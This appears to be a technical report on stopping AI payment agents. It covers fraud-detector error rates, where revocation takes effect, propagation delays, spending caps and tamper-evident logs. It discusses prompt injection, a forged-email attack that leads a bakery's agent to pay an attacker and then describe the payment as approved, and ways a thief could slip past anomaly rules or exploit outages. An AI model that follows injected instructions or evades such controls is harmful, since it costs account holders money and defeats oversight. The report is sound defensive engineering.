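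Ogunsusi's system rejected every payment outside an agent's permitted scope, which only required comparing the payment with the agent's instructions. It sent 97.8% of payments that were within scope but unusual for the agent to review. Compromised agents, which have genuine credentials but are controlled by an attacker, were much harder to catch. The system sent 72.5% of their payments to review and approved 27.3%. A stolen key causes this kind of compromise, which an automatic stop is meant to contain. However, the system judged each payment separately, whereas a trigger that adds up evidence across payments has another opportunity to detect a compromised agent each time it pays.

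Staged responses also need one threshold for restricting an agent and a lower one for restoring it. If the provider lowers the limit when the running total passes 6 and raises it as soon as the total falls below 6, the limit of an agent near that threshold could change several times a day. If the provider waits until the total falls to 2, a sound agent needs about 11 payments to recover. A thief could also make 11 ordinary payments, so automatic restoration is safer for small changes in a limit than for large ones.

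After a full stop, the reviewer who clears the agent has to reset the total to zero. The test then restarts with the same guarantee against false alarms. A score with a single boundary, such as MnemoPay's 650, has no equally simple reset.

### How often fraud detectors are wrong

Ogunsusi's results also show that a low error rate can be misleading. Before the agents were added, the best detector caught 1,429 of 1,501 fraudulent payments and wrongly flagged 720 of about 260,000 legitimate ones, or 0.28%. Two-thirds of its alarms were correct, compared with a tenth in the invented example, mostly because fraud was common in the data, at about one transaction in 173. If fraud occurred in one transaction in 2,000, only about 15% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

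If every alarm stopped an agent, even a low error rate per payment would stop many agents by mistake. At a false alarm rate of 0.28% per payment, an agent that makes 36 payments a day has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm each day, if errors are independent. The complete system, with its checks on agents, rejected or sent to review 1.03% of legitimate payments. Ogunsusi calls this a relatively low burden, which is fair for a system that checks payments individually. But if each of those alarms stopped the agent, about 3,100 of the invented provider's 10,000 agents would stop every day.

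Srivastava and Paul (2026), of the company Gordon AI, come closer to agents' real payments in *Agentic Commerce Bench*. They built the test from summary statistics on 1,068 real x402 settlements, although its payments are artificial. They adjusted their detectors to flag at most 10% of clean sessions for review and block at most 1%, where a session is a series of actions by one agent. In the main run, the detectors flagged 6.5% and blocked 0.9%, but in two further runs they blocked 1.5% and 1.9%, above the target. So many clean sessions shared the highest risk score that any higher threshold would have blocked nothing, so a builder can't fine-tune a trigger when the score has only a few possible values.

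Allowing more false alarms didn't always catch more attacks. The detectors caught 26% of attacks when Srivastava and Paul allowed them to flag 1% of clean sessions, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. False alarms also accumulate when a builder combines several rules. Seven detectors that each flagged 10% of clean sessions would together have flagged 47%, so a builder should set the limit for the whole trigger rather than for each rule.

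The detectors did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud. When a genuine seller charged 15% to 70% too much, they caught only 3% of cases, because honest prices varied over much of the same range. Catching more would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann of the dispute-resolution company Chargebacks911 describes a related problem, "intent drift", in which an agent can stay within its permissions and still buy things its user wouldn't accept. Kossmann wants firms to be able to pause such an agent immediately, but a trigger can't do this if each payment looks normal.

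The stopping rule left out the reviewer's pay, which matters little beside a $5,000 loss but a lot when payments are very small. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was 0.7 cents, and they assume that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. For payments of that size, a stop has to prevent at least 143 more wrong payments to cover the cost of its review. Srivastava and Paul estimate that checking individual payments makes sense only when the typical payment is above about 5 cents. Below that, they suggest that a person should examine an agent only once enough evidence has accumulated against it.

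#### Card payments and bank accounts

Card companies have refused payments automatically for decades, but they still can't reliably measure their false-alarm rate. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* defines this rate as the share of legitimate transactions that a system declines, and says it is hard to measure precisely. Fraud leads to a complaint, but a customer whose card is refused often goes elsewhere. As SEON's *False Declines* points out, the wrongful refusal then leaves no record.

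Estimates of wrongful declines vary widely. SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, reports that 47% of merchants say they wrongly decline up to 5% of legitimate orders. A May 2025 Worldpay blog post, cited in Finextra's *Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?*, puts the figure at 11% of online transactions in the United States. Finextra's blog post *False positives, real revenue damage* gives "as many as 15%" of payments made without a physical card but doesn't explain the method.

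Marchini (2018), in *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, used a different measure and found that 6.7% of consumers had experienced a wrongful decline in 2017. At Worldpay's rate, someone who made ten online purchases a year would have about a 69% chance of at least one wrongful decline. The two figures are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the years between them. The trend may be easier to establish than the rate. Visa cites a 2026 survey of merchants in which false alarms were still rising, although fraud had fallen for the second year in a row.

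Closing a bank account resembles an automatic stop more closely, because the customer can no longer pay at all. According to *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, firms ended 453,230 customer relationships in 2024/25 mainly because of financial crime, 11% more than the year before and about ten times as many as in 2016/17. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these decisions were wrong. In GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*, a researcher at the Prosperity Institute, a think tank, argues that so many people can't all be criminals. UK Finance, which represents the banks, replies that they close accounts only after extensive review. If that's right, people had already checked these decisions, and an automatic stop would probably be wrong more often.

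### Do fraud systems misjudge agents?

According to The Paypers, Chargebacks911 claims that fraud systems built for human shoppers will produce more false alarms as agents do more of the buying. It argues that these systems learned from how people shop, including their devices and how they move through a website, whereas agents behave consistently and methodically. Chargebacks911 provides no data, and it benefits if merchants believe the claim because it sells software that records what an agent was allowed to do.

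In Dentsu's holiday test, the bank flagged four of 22 orders, which seems to support this. But the test didn't compare the results with people placing the same orders, and a run of purchases at four large retailers might have looked suspicious on anyone's card.

Another vendor's test found the opposite problem, with systems that were too lenient with agents. Riskified, which sells fraud detection to online shops, tried OpenAI's Instant Checkout in ChatGPT and found that orders went through that a good fraud system should have declined. According to The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*, the company attributed this to the absence of 34% of the data that fraud models normally use.

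Both vendors could be right about different systems. One fraud model might treat missing data as suspicious, while another ignores it and approves the order. Ogunsusi's experiment can't settle the question because its simulated agents inherited their purchases from artificial human shoppers, so they shopped like people. Srivastava and Paul adjusted their detectors to agents' behaviour but didn't compare them with detectors adjusted to humans. A proper test would run the same fraud model on human and agent payments whose outcomes are known. For now, a provider has good reason to check its existing fraud rules on agents' payments before letting them trigger stops, but it can't assume that all the errors will be false alarms.

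### Running the trigger without enforcing it

The provider can make that check by running the trigger on real payments without letting it stop any agents. Srivastava and Paul's software has a mode for this that scores and records an agent's actions but doesn't interfere. The provider notes every stop the trigger would have made, and reviewers read the logs of those agents as if the stops had been real. They should also read the logs of a random sample of agents that the trigger wouldn't have stopped, or they won't find the faults it missed.

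Alarms are easier to check in a trial than in live operation, because the agent keeps running and its later payments help show whether the alarm was right. In live operation, the provider stops the agent after an alarm, so nobody can see what it would have done next.

The trial has to run long enough to estimate what share of the possible stops are right. The hypothetical provider would record about 40 possible stops on the first day, which leaves the share uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. After two weeks and 560 possible stops, the uncertainty falls to about 2.5 points. The true share then probably lies between 7.5% and 12.5%, and even the low end is just above the break-even of 7.4% with a fast review. Waiting two weeks would cost the provider about $78,000, because the trigger would have saved $5,600 a day. The provider can reduce that loss by enforcing a few clear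 rules from the start, such as refusing payments above the agent's limit.

A small operator can't learn much this way, because with 100 agents and the same base rate it would see one real fault every 20 days. It could instead create faults on purpose. Srivastava and Paul's software can do this without spending any money, by running an agent against simulated sellers that overcharge, add hidden fees or make it pay repeatedly for failed requests. These tests cover only the faults that someone has thought of.

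Trial data can also contain faults that nobody noticed. Srivastava and Paul set their thresholds on sessions they knew were clean because they had generated them. A provider that sets its thresholds on real payments may count an ongoing theft as normal, so it should wait until customers have had time to complain about those payments before using them.

The provider has to keep checking the trigger after it goes live. If the share of correct stops falls below the break-even for the current review time, the trigger is too sensitive or the review is too slow. Many stops on one day among agents from the same operator suggest that a software update has changed how properly working agents behave. If an agent is stopped again within a few payments of being cleared, the trigger is probably still counting the old evidence against it. If account holders report most faults before the trigger catches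 them, the threshold is too high or the software is measuring the wrong things. A month without any stops may mean that the trigger isn't working, which the provider can easily check by running a deliberately faulty test agent.

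## Cutting off the payments

When the trigger fires, every company that could accept the agent's next payment must refuse it. The stop has to work even if the agent ignores it, because the fault that set off the trigger may also keep it from obeying an instruction to stop. A builder can apply the stop in five places: the agent's own software, a gateway between the agent and the payment provider, the token or mandate, the card or account, and the blockchain.

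### Where to apply the stop

The operator can end the agent's program or remove its payment tool, which immediately prevents that copy of the agent from paying. But someone who has stolen the agent's key can keep paying from another computer, and the operator may be slow to act or may be the fraudster. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text on a web page or in a message to take control of an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Stopping the agent's software is worth doing only if someone also blocks its payments in a place the agent can't reach.

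One place to cut off an agent's payments is a gateway. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, describes a version called a broker. The agent asks the broker to perform an action under a named grant. The broker checks the agent's identity and the local rules, obtains a temporary credential, carries out the action and returns only the result. The agent never holds a key, so a thief can't copy one from it. Whoever runs the gateway can refuse the agent's next request. However, the agent can still pay by another route, such as a card the account holder has saved in its browser. A large gateway also runs on many servers, and any server with an outdated copy of the agent's status will keep letting payments through.

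The company that issued a token can cancel it. Stripe's shared payment tokens let an agent pay one seller up to a set amount until a set time, and the platform that issued the token can revoke it before then. Visa's and Mastercard's token systems let a card issuer suspend a token and later reactivate it without replacing the card, as banks do when a customer loses a phone with a card stored on it. Suspending the token suits an automatic stop because the account holder can keep using the card. The suspension takes effect at the next payment, since every payment made with the token goes through the network. A signed mandate is harder to cancel because a shop can verify the signature without contacting anyone.

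Blocking the card or account works in the same way but affects more payments. The issuer refuses the next request for approval, usually within seconds, and the shop doesn't need to know anything about the agent. If the agent shares a card with the account holder, the account holder can't pay either. On cards that businesses issue through Stripe, an automatic stop should set the status to "inactive", which is reversible, rather than "canceled", which is permanent. A few payments may still get through during an outage, when card networks can approve payments for an issuer under rules agreed beforehand.

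On a blockchain, the account holder can cancel an allowance by sending a transaction that sets it to zero. The cancellation takes effect when the blockchain includes that transaction, which may take a few seconds or much longer if the network is busy. Any payment that the blockchain processes first still goes through. Either the account holder or the spender can revoke Coinbase's Spend Permissions, which let a chosen party spend up to a fixed amount per period. A separate scoring service cannot cancel an allowance or revoke a Spend Permission unless the account holder has already given it that power.

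Many x402 payments involve no allowance, because the agent signs transfers from a wallet it controls. The payment provider can refuse to broadcast them, but the agent may be able to use another provider. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze an address, but a low reputation score is unlikely to make it do so. The most dependable protection for such wallets is to keep the balance small.

### How a shop finds out

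If a shop verifies permissions itself, it also needs a way to know when one has ended. The simplest way is to put an expiry time in the token. The shop's software compares that time with its clock, so the permission ends even if every message about the stop gets lost. But a trigger can't bring the expiry time forward, so a token with four hours left will work for four hours unless the shop makes some other check.

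RFC 7009, an internet standard from 2013, adds a way to cancel OAuth tokens before they expire. An app sends the token to the server that issued it, and the server invalidates it. OAuth apps often hold two tokens, a short-lived one for access and a longer-lived one for obtaining replacements. If the app cancels the longer-lived token, the server should also cancel the access tokens based on the same permission, if it can. However, RFC 7009 only defines a request from the app, which here is the agent's own software. A payment provider that wants to stop an agent needs its own way to cancel the tokens, and shops that never contact the issuing server won't know a token has been cancelled, whether by the app or the provider.

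A shop can avoid that problem by checking with the issuer before accepting each payment. For OAuth tokens, the standard for this check is RFC 7662, under which the server reports whether a token is active. The check adds a short delay to each payment, and the shop has to decide what to do when the server doesn't respond. Accepting payments during an outage would let revoked agents keep spending, while refusing them would block every other agent too. The invented provider from the previous section handles about 250 payments a minute, so refusing payments during a ten-minute outage would block around 2,500, nearly all of them legitimate.

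*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), another individual proposal to the IETF, varies the revocation check according to risk. For low-risk actions, shops and other services can rely on a published list of revoked agents, which the registry must update every 15 minutes. For sensitive actions, they must check the agent's status live each time and refuse the action if the check fails. The riskiest permission the agent requests determines which rule applies, and a service may not choose the looser rule for speed.

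A published list puts less load on the issuer than live checks. The IETF's Token Status List design gives each token a numbered position in a long, compressed list, where its entry shows whether it is valid, invalid or suspended. The suspended status suits an automatic stop pending review. A shop downloads the whole list and looks up the entry itself, so the issuer doesn't find out where the agent is shopping.

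The delay comes from updating and storing the list. Suppose the issuer rebuilds it every 60 seconds and each shop keeps its copy for five minutes. If the trigger fires just after a rebuild, the new status appears almost a minute later. A shop that downloaded the old list just before then will use it for another five minutes, so it can accept a revoked mandate for about six minutes in total. The average for a single shop is about three minutes, but a thief can try several shops and use whichever has the oldest copy.

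The issuer can also notify shops of a revocation without waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending another company a signed message about an event, such as the end of a login session. The recipient decides how to respond, so for this to work, shops have to subscribe in advance and act on the message. Fane's proposal requires a signed message about a revoked agent to reach every member of its network within 60 seconds.

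Revocation by message applies only to members. Fane designed the payment and access tokens so that outside systems can verify them as ordinary signed tokens. An outside shop that receives no revocation message could therefore keep accepting a token until it expires, and a standard token lasts four hours. A member that was offline when the message was sent might do the same, since Fane doesn't require members to check for missed revocations.

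These differences matter most for fast agents. The table shows the longest delay for an agent that makes 1,000 payments an hour at $50 each, assuming that nothing else stops it:

| Method | Longest delay | Payments let through | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone, with a one-hour mandate | 60 minutes | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| Singla's list for low-risk actions | 15 minutes | 250 | $12,500 |
| One-minute list with a five-minute cache | 6 minutes | 100 | $5,000 |
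| Fane's pushed message | 1 minute | 17 | $850 |
| Live check | Until the next payment | 0 | $0 |

The figures for Singla and Fane come from requirements in their proposals, not measurements, and Singla's would rise if shops kept old copies of the list. An ordinary agent loses much less. Agents at the invented provider pay $100 about once every 40 minutes, so a six-minute delay would cost an average of $15.

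Fane also describes a way to combine expiry with monitoring. An agent would carry a signed statement that its behaviour looks normal, valid for at most 60 seconds. If shops required a current statement, the trigger could stop an agent by blocking the next one. Lost messages would then do no harm, but an outage at the issuing service would stop all agents within a minute. According to Fane, no software produces these statements yet.

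### What AP2 provides

AP2 has changed since the version described earlier, which used cart and intent mandates. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate, like the earlier intent mandate, sets the conditions for purchases made while the account holder is absent. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase and presents it with the open one. The shop checks the checkout mandates, and the payment provider checks the payment mandates before it releases a card token or other credential.

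AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime that allows the agent to finish its task. Open mandates last one hour in the examples in *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. That is long enough to buy shoes now, but an agent told to buy them when their price drops below $100, another of AP2's examples, may need a mandate that lasts for weeks. AP2 also lets developers leave out the expiry time.

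Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't include a step for revoking a mandate. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires whoever receives a mandate to verify the signatures and check that the closed mandate keeps the fixed details of the open one and that the purchase meets the conditions. It doesn't require a check on whether the account holder has withdrawn permission. AP2 does recommend that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates, but it treats similar controls in outside apps, such as a bank's, as out of scope. Relying on the shopping agent fits badly with AP2's assumption that any agent may be an attacker, since a compromised agent could show the account holder that it had deleted a mandate and continue to use it.

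The payment provider can still stop the agent by declining to release the new credential that the agent needs for each purchase in AP2's sequence. AP2 also allows providers, card networks and payment processors to invalidate credentials they have already issued, though this appears in the specification as a defence against an agent that uses one mandate for several purchases. An AP2 agent that pays through one provider is therefore fairly easy to stop, but if its mandate permits payment methods from several companies, each company has to stop it separately.

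A developer could add a status check to AP2 in two ways. One would be to use the optional field for a token's status in AP2's credential format, but AP2 doesn't require shops to read it. The safer way would be to write the check as one of the mandate's conditions. AP2 lets developers define new conditions, and anyone who receives a mandate with a condition they don't recognise must refuse it. A shop that couldn't check the status would then have to reject the purchase or ask the account holder to approve it directly. AP2 also lets agents withhold parts of a mandate to protect the account holder's privacy, so the developer would need to make sure the agent couldn't withhold this condition.

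Google transferred AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Any official revocation step would now have to come through the alliance.

### Sharif's one-second rule

The first version of Sharif's draft sets a much stricter target. A developer can revoke an agent at any time, and the revocation must take effect within one second. The scoring service must also be able to freeze one agent, all of a developer's agents, or every agent it covers, and a freeze must immediately stop all payments by the affected agents.

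The scoring service can't stop payments by itself, because Sharif also forbids it from being part of the payment path. Shops and other platforms check an agent's score with the service before they start a payment, then decide whether to continue. If they don't check, they won't find out about the freeze. The one-second rule therefore sets a deadline for the service to update its response, but not for payments to stop.

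The gap widens when the service is unreachable. Sharif recommends that shops then refuse new agents but rely on stored scores for agents they have already verified. The first version sets no maximum age for a stored score, so a shop could accept a revoked agent for as long as the outage lasted. An attacker who had stolen a trusted agent's key would have a reason to cause an outage. Sharif acknowledges that a flood of requests from many computers could get around the service's rate limits.

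An outage would also weaken the daily spending limit. The scoring service adds up an agent's payments across all shops, whereas each shop knows only about its own sales. If an agent with a $5,000 daily limit visited ten shops during an outage, each could allow it to spend $5,000, for a total of $50,000.

Shops may store scores even when the service is working. Sharif recommends limiting each internet address to 120 queries a minute. A large shop would exceed that if it checked each payment separately. It could ask about several agents at once, as the draft allows, but it would also be tempted to reuse recent answers.

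A builder could reduce these risks by having stored scores expire after, for example, five minutes, and by allowing only small payments during an outage. With a limit of $50 per agent at each shop, ten shops could lose at most $500 in total to one agent. Honest agents could still buy a replacement part or a train ticket, but larger purchases would have to wait.

### Why the spending cap matters more than speed

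Even a stop that reaches every shop within one second can be too late. At Sharif's level L3, an agent can spend up to $1,000 per payment and $5,000 per day. A thief who takes over such an agent can use up the daily limit in about a minute by making ten payments of $500.

If a thief makes ten $500 payments to new recipients within a minute, Sharif's rules might not flag any of them as serious. The rules treat only more than ten payments in a minute as an anomaly, and $500 is well below the $850 needed to count as probing. A $500 payment is also not unusually large for an agent whose payments average at least $100, and new recipients produce only an informational notice. If the thief also works during the agent's usual hours, the money is gone before any rule triggers a stop.

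The largest possible loss in a day is the smaller of two amounts:

loss = min(remaining cap, spending per minute × (detection delay + propagation time))

A thief who spends $5,000 a minute reaches a $5,000 daily cap in one minute. If the trigger fires after 30 seconds and the stop takes one second to take effect, the loss is about $2,600. If the stop takes six minutes, the loss is $5,000. The faster stop saves $2,400 here, but it would save nothing that day if the trigger fired after a minute or more. A $1,000 daily cap would limit that day's loss to $1,000 in all of these cases, even if nobody noticed the theft.

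A daily cap limits what a thief can take before anyone reacts, but it doesn't end the theft. Under Sharif's rules, the cap covers a rolling 24-hour period, so the thief can take another $5,000 each day, for a total of $50,000 over ten days. Revoking the agent's payment permissions prevents further losses.

The account holder can also cap spending over shorter periods. With an extra limit of $500 an hour, an honest agent could still spend $5,000 over ten hours, but the thief would get only one $500 payment in the first hour. A stop that took six minutes would then be fast enough in most cases. An hourly limit would hinder an agent that buys all its supplies on Monday morning, so the limit has to match how the agent normally spends.

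AP2 lets the account holder write such limits into the mandate, including a maximum price per purchase, a list of permitted shops, and a total budget for repeated payments. To enforce a budget, a company must know what the agent has already spent under that mandate, and a processor that works for only one shop may not know about purchases elsewhere. If the agent uses only one payment provider, that provider is better placed to track the total.

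### Payments a stop doesn't reach

After the issuer approves a card payment, the shop often doesn't collect the money until it ships the goods. If the provider blocks the card in between, the shop can normally still collect, because it relied on the issuer's approval. Preventing the charge means asking the shop to cancel the order.

Cancelling every open order automatically would usually be a mistake. In the earlier example, nine out of ten stops were false alarms, so most of the cancelled orders would have been legitimate. The software could instead list the open orders with each shop's cancellation deadline, so the reviewer can deal with the most urgent ones first.

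Subscriptions can also continue after a stop. Once an agent has signed up for a service, the seller charges the stored card each month without contacting the agent, so closing the gateway or deleting the agent's profile doesn't affect those charges. Blocking the card stops them, but may also interrupt services the account holder needs. Replacing the card may not stop them, since card networks can pass the new details to sellers. By contrast, if an agent uses an AP2 mandate to buy the same item every month, it has to sign a new closed mandate each time, so the provider can refuse the next purchase. A builder who wants to be able to stop repeated payments should prefer this to a stored card.

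Nobody can reverse a completed blockchain transfer without the recipient's cooperation, and the same is true of many instant bank transfers. An x402 payment that hasn't reached the blockchain can still go through after the agent's permissions are revoked, because the agent's signature remains valid for a set period and anyone who holds it can submit the payment during that time. The signer can cancel the payment, but only if the cancellation reaches the blockchain first. Short validity periods reduce this risk. For large transfers to new recipients, a provider could also wait ten minutes before sending the money, to give the trigger time to fire. This delay isn't practical when an agent is buying data it needs within a second.

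Some agents pass part of their authority to other agents. An agent planning a trip, for example, might have one helper book flights and another book hotels. If the provider stops only the first agent, the helpers may still be able to pay. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover this kind of delegation. Under Fane's proposal, each helper's token names the agents that passed on the authority and limits how many more times it can be passed on. A company that checks the whole chain can refuse the helper once it learns that any agent in the chain has lost its permission.

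Fane also prevents a helper from receiving broader permissions than the agent that delegated to it. This doesn't necessarily limit total spending. An agent that may spend $5,000 could give the same permission to three helpers, who could together spend $15,000 unless a single company counts all their payments against one budget. Singla's proposal has separate revocations for an agent, one of its permissions, and a delegation, so a provider could stop an agent from paying but still let it read the emails that explain what went wrong.

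Stopping payments can also leave an order half finished. Suppose an agent has paid $600 for a non-refundable flight but hasn't booked the hotel. If the alarm was false, the account holder has a flight but no hotel. Letting the agent finish related purchases would avoid this, but a thief could describe almost anything as related. It's safer to show the account holder which parts are complete and let them book the hotel themselves.

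If a shop accepted a payment but its confirmation arrived after the stop, the agent may treat the purchase as failed when it restarts and pay again. AP2 addresses this by requiring agents to wait for a signed rejection before using another open mandate for the purchase. A payment provider that refuses a mandate must return a signed error, so stopping the agent at the provider also produces a clear record of which purchases failed. For other payment methods, a unique order number lets the shop recognise the second attempt as a duplicate.

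### Kill switches in share trading

Share trading offers the closest tested precedent for stopping software that spends money too quickly. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital had new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new software accidentally activated it. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system made more than four million trades while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million.

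According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while trading continued. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it had worked, so those servers ran the old code too and the losses grew. An automatic stop avoids this risk because nobody has to diagnose the fault first. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected that account to automatic controls on the firm's total exposure. A payment cap would be just as ineffective if the software only reported that an agent had exceeded it.

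The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 already applied at the time, and Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under it. The rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be errors or duplicates, though it doesn't explicitly require a kill switch. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't leave them to the customer whose software sends the orders. For agents, the equivalent would be a payment provider that enforces the cap itself rather than relying on the operator.

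The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, have applied since 2018 and come closer to an automatic stop. A trading firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at every market immediately. It must also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat. Once the strategy reaches that limit, the system must switch off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This closely resembles an automatic stop followed by a human review, except that the trigger is a count rather than a reputation score.

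The comparison has limits. A trading firm knows every market it is connected to and can send cancellations to all of them, while an agent may pay through several companies that have no shared way to stop it. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, though at a heavy loss, but an account holder often can't return a wrong purchase or recover a transfer. A trading firm that stops its own software after a false alarm loses its own business, whereas a payment provider that stops an agent can leave the account holder with the late fees. In both cases, a stop affects only transactions that haven't been completed. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel unexecuted orders, not completed trades.

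### Measuring the delay with a drill

A payment provider can measure propagation time by stopping a test agent on purpose. The agent needs its own account with a small balance, and access to test shops that use the same systems as real ones. The drill has six steps:

1. The provider gives the test agent every form of payment permission that its real agents use, including one permission passed on to a helper.
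2. The agent and its helper start making one-cent payments every second by each route.
3. The provider fires the trigger and records the exact time.
4. The agent ignores the stop and keeps trying to pay.
5. For each route, the provider records the last accepted payment and the reason for the first refusal.
6. A reviewer restores the permission, and the provider measures how long it takes for payments to work again.

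The propagation time is the longest delay on any route, since a thief needs only one open route. The reason for each refusal matters because a spending limit or a rule against rapid payments could block the test agent before the stop reaches the shop, making the stop look faster than it is. The provider should exempt the test agent from those rules during the drill.

A single drill can easily miss the longest delays. When the issuer rebuilds the list every minute and shops keep each copy for five minutes, the delay can reach six minutes, but a drill at a random time has only a 10% chance of finding a delay of more than five. Twenty such drills have an 88% chance of finding at least one that long.

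Some drills should include failures. The provider can disconnect the scoring service to see whether shops use stored scores, withhold a pushed message from one shop, or trigger the revocation after a card approval but before the shop collects the money. It should repeat the drill whenever it adds a payment method or partner, because one company that never receives the stop can keep accepting the agent's payments until the permission expires.

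## Logs that a reviewer can rely on

After the payments stop, a reviewer has to decide whether stopping them was right, usually from little more than records. Wagner and Mushahwar, two lawyers who advise companies on payment disputes, warn that three situations may look alike early in a dispute: a genuine agent misread its instructions, a criminal took control of a genuine agent, or a criminal's agent posed as a genuine one. They want each company to hold records and be able to authenticate them, preserve them, link them to a particular transaction and produce them on request.

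### What to record

A reviewer needs to answer five questions, which together determine what the log should contain:

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What did the account holder allow? | Every version of the mandate, with its limits, its expiry time and the time of signing |
| What was the agent told, and by whom? | The account holder's messages, the operator's standing instructions, and a copy of each email or web page the agent read, with its source |
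| What did the agent do? | Every action and its result, including refused attempts, with the version of the agent's software |
| What did the payment provider record? | The amount, the recipient's account, the order number, and whether the payment was refused, approved or collected |
| Why did the trigger fire? | The rule and its version, the threshold, and the figures that the rule used |

The log should include the figures behind the trigger, which are easy to forget. With the cumulative-sum test, these are the evidence from every payment since the total last stood at zero. They let the reviewer see which payments caused the stop, such as a run of payments to new suppliers. Without them, the reviewer knows only that something triggered the stop.

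### A stopped payment for flour

Suppose a bakery's agent usually buys flour from a supplier called Northmill. One Monday it tries to pay $2,400 to Easton Flour, which it has never paid before, and the payment provider stops it. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 08:58:10 | Operator | The owner tells the agent to order this week's flour from Easton instead of Northmill |
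| 09:12:04 | Payment provider | The owner signs a mandate for Easton Flour, up to $3,000 per order |
| 09:12:40 | Accounting software | The owner saves Easton's supplier form, with an account number ending in 7731 |
| 10:40:18 | Mail server | The agent opens an email in Easton's name that gives a "new" account ending in 4408; the sender check failed |
| 10:41:02 | Gateway | The agent requests a payment of $2,400 to Easton Flour, account ending in 4408 |
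| 10:41:02 | Payment provider | Name and amount match the mandate; rule 7, version 3, fires (first payment above $2,000 to an unfamiliar account) |
| 10:41:03 | Payment provider | The provider refuses the payment and suspends the agent |
| 10:41:09 | Agent | "I was paying our approved flour supplier for this week's order." |

The agent tried to pay an account that the owner never supplied, which is easy to mistake for a false alarm because the owner did change suppliers that morning. The account number first appears in an email that failed the mail server's check of whether the sender was genuine. Forwarding can make an honest email fail that check, so the reviewer should call Easton on the phone number from the supplier form. If Easton hasn't changed its account, the email was an attack.

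Small differences in the log would have led to other conclusions. If the agent had tried to pay the account ending in 7731, the stop would have been a false alarm caused by a legitimate change of vendor. If there had been no email and the account ending in 4408 had belonged to the bakery's egg supplier, the likely explanation would have been that the agent mixed up two suppliers. Rule 7 would have fired in all three cases, as long as the agent hadn't paid that account before.

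Whether an agent was compromised or made an error can also affect who pays. Mușat (2026), in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*, reports that the card company's planned purchase protection would cover an agent's errors, but that the company would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud.

The mandate check didn't detect the problem because the mandate identified Easton only by name. Adding a website, as AP2's examples do for permitted shops, wouldn't have helped. For bank transfers, the mandate should include the account number.

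### Hash chains

The operator might later want to delete the 10:40 entry because it shows that the operator's agent fell for a forged email. A hash chain can expose such a deletion. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always produces the same code, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

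The logging software builds the chain as follows:

1. It computes the hash of the first entry.
2. It joins that hash to the second entry and computes the hash of the two together.
3. It does the same for each new entry, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.
4. It regularly sends the latest hash to another party, such as the payment provider.

In symbols, *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ entry *n*), where ‖ means joining two texts.

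In a toy version, the entries are payments of $100, $250 and $2,400, and each hash is calculated by multiplying the previous hash by seven, adding the payment and keeping the last three digits. Starting from zero, the hashes are 100, 950 and 050. If someone later changes $250 to $260, the last two hashes become 960 and 120, and anyone who kept the original 050 will notice. This toy function is easy to cheat, because changing the last payment to $3,400 also gives 050. SHA-256 makes such substitutions impractical.

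Both parties must hash exactly the same text, so UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires software to put order data into one fixed form before hashing it. Otherwise, two systems that listed the same details in a different sequence would get different hashes.

Sending the latest hash to someone else is essential, because an operator that controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash. If the operator sends the hash once an hour, it can still rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected, which could include 1,000 payments by a fast agent. Sending the hash every minute would take only about 46 kilobytes a day.

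Even then, the chain doesn't prove that the log is complete or true. If the software never recorded the email, or recorded a false sender, the chain would still pass every check. The operator can also refuse to hand over the log. Chishti and colleagues point out that signed logs can prove who wrote an entry but don't stop the operator from deleting others. They propose storing hashes on a blockchain that no single participant controls. This would help show that an operator is withholding or altering something, but nobody can reconstruct a missing email from its hash.

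### Second copies and matching

The remedy for a withheld log is a full copy kept where the operator can't delete it. The account holder could keep this copy, or an independent service could store it encrypted. Contracts have to provide for this in advance. Wagner and Mushahwar advise companies to check whether their agreements with agent platforms give them access to the logs they would need in a dispute.

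To find payments missing from the agent's log, the reviewer can compare it with the payment provider's own records, since a second copy of an incomplete log would lack the same entries. If a payment appears only in the provider's records, the logging software may have failed, or a thief may be using a copied key on another computer, where nothing writes to the agent's log. A payment that appears only in the agent's log may have failed, or the entry may be false.

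This comparison is much easier if both sides use the same transaction number. Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, the documentation for a code library that implements AP2, describes a receipt with separate confirmation numbers from the shop, the payment processor and the card network. Only the shop's number is required, so a reviewer may still have to match some payments by amount and time, which becomes unreliable when an agent makes hundreds of identical payments.

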